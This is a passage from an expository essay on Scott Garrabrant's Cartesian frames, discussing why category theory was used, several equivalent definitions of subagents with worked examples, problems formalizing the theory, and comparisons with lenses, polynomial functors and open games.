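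The new name is therefore reasonable for the interpretation, as "classification" was for Barwise and Seligman's, but it has made the work harder to find. Vannucci's 2024 paper on games and Chu spaces surveys earlier attempts to treat games with category theory, yet it cites neither Garrabrant's posts nor the 2021 paper. Readers of the posts would have to know the term "effectivity function" to discover that social choice theorists had been studying ensurable sets since 1982.

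## Why category theory was chosen, and what it costs

An effectivity function is a list of sets and can be used without category theory. Garrabrant could have presented frames in a similar way, as tables with definitions of control and observation, and at first he did. In a talk on 25 October 2020, he defined control and observation, and proved that an agent can't observe what it controls, before his slides introduced morphisms. He named three conceptual sources for the theory: Hutter's model of agents and environments, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. None of these relies on category theory. Pearl infers which variables come before others from the statistical dependence among them, and Garrabrant hoped to infer time from the pattern of repeated worlds in a similar way.

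### Reasons given and reasons reconstructed

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* comes closest to giving an explicit reason for using category theory when it says that Chu spaces can express many different relationships between frames. This fits Garrabrant's complaint that older models don't allow switching between ways of dividing up the world. If no frame is the true one, much of the theory has to be about how frames are related, and category theory is designed to study such relationships.

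He also says he borrowed from linear logic because many of its operations turn out to mean something for agents. The product does, and he uses it to define observation. The tensor fits less well because it can give a team spurious environments.

Two further reasons for the choice are partly inferred. Garrabrant calls the symmetry between agent and environment a key aspect of frames, and in the talk he used self-duality to illustrate it. He doesn't say he chose Chu spaces for this symmetry, but it is an obvious attraction because every theorem about agents gives a corresponding theorem about environments without a separate proof.

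The other argument for arrows concerns labels. Garrabrant wants to delete the labels from the table of a game and see what one can still infer about it. Definitions that use only arrows can't depend on labels, but neither can a definition like "some row lies entirely within S", which uses no arrows, so this argument is weak. Arrows also don't ignore duplicates. There is one morphism from 1 to a frame for each agent option, so the driver's frame with two highway junctions has three such morphisms and the two-road frame has two. We still need homotopy to treat these frames as the same.

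Arrows make some proofs shorter. Recall that 1_S is a single row containing each world in S once. A morphism from 1_S to C picks out a row of C whose entries all belong to S, so the agent of C can ensure S exactly when such a morphism exists. Composing it with a morphism from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D. This proves that morphisms preserve guarantees without looking at any entries, although the proof with entries was also only one sentence long.

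Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a purely categorical treatment would streamline proofs and help with problems in formal philosophy, and they list it as future work.

### The subagent definition as a test

C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥. Morphisms to ⊥ correspond to environment options, but even a reader who remembers this may not see how the definition describes one agent being part of another.

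We can restate the definition of a subagent without arrows. We replace each row of C with a row of D, and we may use the same row of D more than once. The replacement is allowed if every column of the resulting matrix already occurs in C. Then C is a subagent of D exactly when, for each column of C, some allowed replacement produces that column.

Garrabrant has an example in which Alice and Bob choose between cake and pie. As a team, they face no uncertainty, so their frame is a single column containing "cake" and "pie". Alice is the leader, and she can either choose for them or leave the choice to Bob:

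| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

We produce the first column by replacing "leave it to Bob" with the team's row for cake, and the second by replacing it with the team's row for pie. In both cases we replace "choose cake" and "choose pie" with the matching rows. Both replacements are allowed, so Alice is a subagent of the team.

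No single replacement produces both columns, because the team's frame has only one column. In their 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues mistakenly say in passing that the definition is equivalent to having one morphism whose backward function reaches every environment option of C. By that standard, Alice wouldn't be a subagent of her own team. Their proofs use the correct condition, which allows a different morphism for each environment option.

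In another version, C is equivalent to D°(Z), where Z is a frame whose "worlds" are D's agent options. Here Z is Alice's table, with each entry read as what the team does. Garrabrant regards the arrow version as the most elegant, the Z version as the easiest to understand, and the column version as the easiest to use.

| Version | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows to ⊥ | proving facts about chains of subagents | seeing what the relation means |
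| Replacing rows | checking small examples | following a chain of several frames |
| A frame Z over D's options | seeing who decides what | showing that C is not a subagent, since we have to rule out every Z |

The arrow version makes it easy to prove that the subagent relation is transitive. Suppose C is a subagent of D, and D is a subagent of K. Any morphism from C to ⊥ goes through D, and its second part, from D to ⊥, goes through K. So the whole morphism goes through K, and C is a subagent of K. In the version with replaced rows, we would have to combine two replacements and check the columns again.

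The symmetry between agent and environment is useful here too. Garrabrant distinguishes two kinds of subagent. As *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* puts it, additive subagents have fewer options, like someone who has made a commitment, while multiplicative subagents have less refined options, like one player in a football team. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when two things hold:

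- C is a subagent of D;
- D* is a subagent of C*.

In other words, the player is part of the team, and the team's environment is part of the player's environment. The two-road driver meets only the first condition relative to the three-road driver. The second requires a morphism between their frames that uses the country road, and there is none because the two-road frame contains no 6. This test would be hard to think of without the dual.

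For additive subagents, the matrix definition is simpler than the arrow version. Up to biextensional equivalence, C is an additive subagent of D if we can get C by deleting rows of D. The arrow version requires a single morphism from C to D through which every morphism from C to ⊥ factors up to homotopy. Without homotopy, a frame with two identical columns wouldn't count as an additive subagent of its own collapse, because a single morphism could reach only one of the two columns.

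### Is a short definition a natural one?

Garrabrant also values the arrow version because he treats its brevity as evidence. He claims that a team member and someone who has made a commitment are instances of one concept, and he cites the simplicity of the definition as part of his support. In 2021 he told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that the definition was "kind of opaque, but very short". He said its agreement with another definition shows that it is about something we care about, and its simplicity shows that the concept is natural.

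Brevity is weak evidence for the definition, because other definitions are just as short. "There is a morphism from C to D" is even shorter, and it defines the relation of being at least as strong. A reader with experience in category theory asked why Garrabrant hadn't used the standard notion of a subobject. For frames, this requires a morphism from C to D whose forward function never merges two options and whose backward function reaches every environment option of C. Any such C is a subagent of D, but not every subagent is a subobject. Alice's frame is not a subobject of the team's, because it has two environment options and a function from the team's one environment option can't reach both. The standard notion would have left out some team members. Category theory supplied the language for Garrabrant's definition, but he had to choose the definition by considering what it implied about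 agents.

A theorem in the 2021 paper supports his claim better. Whenever C is a subagent of D, there is a frame between them that is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. Suppose the three-road driver and her navigator agree never to take the country road. She then either insists on the seaside road or lets the navigator pick between the seaside road and the highway. To get from the three-road frame to hers, we first delete the country road and then divide the remaining choice between her and the navigator. Every case of the general relation splits up this way, so the relation covers only commitments and teams.

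It also allows two agents to be subagents of each other even when their frames aren't equivalent, which we wouldn't expect of "part of". Alice is a subagent of the team, and the team is also a subagent of Alice. If she commits to never leaving the choice to Bob, her two remaining rows are "cake, cake" and "pie, pie", and merging the identical columns gives the team's frame. Garrabrant has no simple description of when this happens. He conjectures that for finite frames it requires something like adding or deleting mixtures of other options, as leaving the choice to Bob is a mixture of cake and pie.

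### The cost to readers

Garrabrant and colleagues chose matrices for their main text because decision theorists know them better. Using both matrices and arrows requires proving that the two agree. Eleven of the claims in the appendices only connect different definitions of a subagent or of one of its two special kinds.

Rohin Shah tests theoretical work of this kind by asking whether someone can explain the key results without difficult notation, and he thought Garrabrant's series did very well. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. The main exception was the general definition of a subagent, which he found so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary.

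One result he explains in words is that an agent can observe a fact exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it gives back the original frame, up to equivalence. To *internalize* a fact is to let the agent settle it, and to *externalize* it is to let the environment settle it while the agent prepares a response to each answer. For the umbrella's owner, internalizing the rain gives a single column with all four worlds, since she now settles both the weather and the umbrella. Externalizing the rain then gives the four-option frame. She can therefore observe the rain if she started with four options, but not if she started with two, because she has then gained two more.

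Shah's verdict supports the theory but weakens the case for the notation, because his explanation uses operations on tables and needs no arrows. But he left out the definition for which Garrabrant makes the strongest claims about arrows.

Dense notation also makes mistakes easier to miss. Ramana Kumar noticed that one claim in Garrabrant (2020), *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, didn't match its proof, because two prime marks were missing. Garrabrant replied that the proof was right and that the claim as printed was trivial.

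### Too many frames for a set

A proof-checking program can catch such mistakes if somebody first translates the theory into a formal language. One reader was translating it into higher-order logic, which several such programs use, and ran into a problem because the reader's definition of a category required its objects to form a set, but there is no set of all frames over W.

Suppose there were a set X of all Cartesian frames over a given set of possible worlds. For every subset of X, we can build a frame whose agent options are the members of that subset and which has no environment options. Different subsets give different frames, so X would have at least as many members as subsets. But Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, so X cannot exist.

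Mathematicians usually avoid this by letting the objects form a class, which is a collection that may be too large to be a set. Higher-order logic in its usual form has no classes, so the reader needed a smaller collection of frames that was still closed under the operations. The internal hom makes this difficult. Suppose C has an infinite set A of agent options, and D has two agent options and no environment options. Every function from A to D's agent options then gives a morphism from C to D, so C ⊸ D has as many agent options as A has subsets, which is a larger infinity. We can repeat this step indefinitely with C ⊸ D in place of C, and no single type in the logic is large enough to hold all the results.

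The reader asked whether finite frames would be enough. Garrabrant thought little would be lost, as he had mostly been imagining finite cases. He expected to need infinite frames only if somebody extended the theory to randomized strategies. There are only finitely many morphisms between two finite frames, so the operations on finite frames always produce finite frames.

Restricting the category to finite frames causes a problem for the subagent definition. The frame ⊥ has one agent option for each world, so it is finite only if W is. If W is infinite, the category doesn't contain ⊥, and we can't state the definition in its original form. We could replace ⊥ with ⊥_S, where S is the set of worlds that appear in C or D, but S would depend on the pair of frames. The version of the definition with replaced rows works unchanged.

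### Lenses, polynomial functors and open games

Other categories have arrows with a forward and a backward part. A *lens* from a pair of sets (A, E) to a pair (B, F) consists of a function *g* from A to B and a function *h* from A × F to E. For example, let A and E both be the set of possible address books, and B and F both the set of possible phone numbers. Then *g* looks up Ana's number, and *h* takes the old address book and a new number for Ana and returns the updated book.

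A morphism of frames is a lens whose backward function does not depend on the agent's option in A, and for which both ways of computing the world give the same result. Lenses without these restrictions would be a poor way to compare frames. The result of Bloomfield and colleagues shows that letting the backward function depend on the agent's option erases too many distinctions.

Lenses describe processes much better than frames do. A machine with sets of states S, outputs O and inputs I has one function that gives the output for each state and another that gives the next state from the current state and the input. Together they form a lens from (S, S) to (O, I). For example, an agent might press a left or right button, then press the same one again if the lamp comes on and switch if it doesn't. As a machine, this agent needs only two states and can run forever. In a frame, its behaviour is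 one row among those for all possible policies, of which there are 8 for two cycles, 128 for three and 2¹⁰²³ for ten.

*Polynomial functors* also let the set of possible inputs depend on the output. Suppose someone can either ask a yes-or-no question or roll a die. The polynomial *y*² + *y*⁶ describes her two outputs, one with two possible inputs and the other with six. A frame can represent this too, but every environment option has to include both an answer and a roll, so there are 2 × 6 = 12 columns. Each column specifies what the die would have shown even if she asks the question.

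Any such polynomial gives a frame in this way, but most frames, including the two-option umbrella frame, don't come from one. Carrying the umbrella and leaving it each have two possible inputs, rain and sun, so the polynomial is 2*y*² and its frame has four columns. In one of them, it rains only if she leaves her umbrella at home. The original frame has no such column, because the weather doesn't depend on what she does.

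Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn developed *open games*, which use lenses to build games out of parts. A part receives an observation and sends out a choice. Later it receives a payoff and can pass one back to earlier parts. Each strategy for a part gives a lens, and a further rule determines which strategies are in equilibrium, given the rest of the game. In the ultimatum game, we connect the proposer's choice to the responder's observation, so the model includes the order of moves and the responder's knowledge of the offer. In the frame for the same game, we have to infer both.

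These languages are more useful than frames for someone who already knows who the players are and what passes between them. They represent sequence and feedback, and open games also represent preferences. But they require us to specify in advance the inputs and outputs that Garrabrant wanted to derive. To ask whether a goalkeeper is part of a team, or whether a person's options show that she knew the weather, we need a description that doesn't already assume the answer.

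Within a year, Garrabrant moved on to another formalism, finite factored sets. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with several ways of dividing it into parts, such that choosing one part from each division always leaves exactly one possibility, much as two coordinates determine a point. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant said he hoped much of the theory of Cartesian frames would carry over. His new version of the subagent definition says that once we know what D does, learning what C does tells us nothing more about the world. He presented it as a translation of the definition with arrows to ⊥, but the translated relation stays the same if we swap the subagent with the world, and he thought something might have been lost. He also said he was a little more confused about how to define an agent than before.
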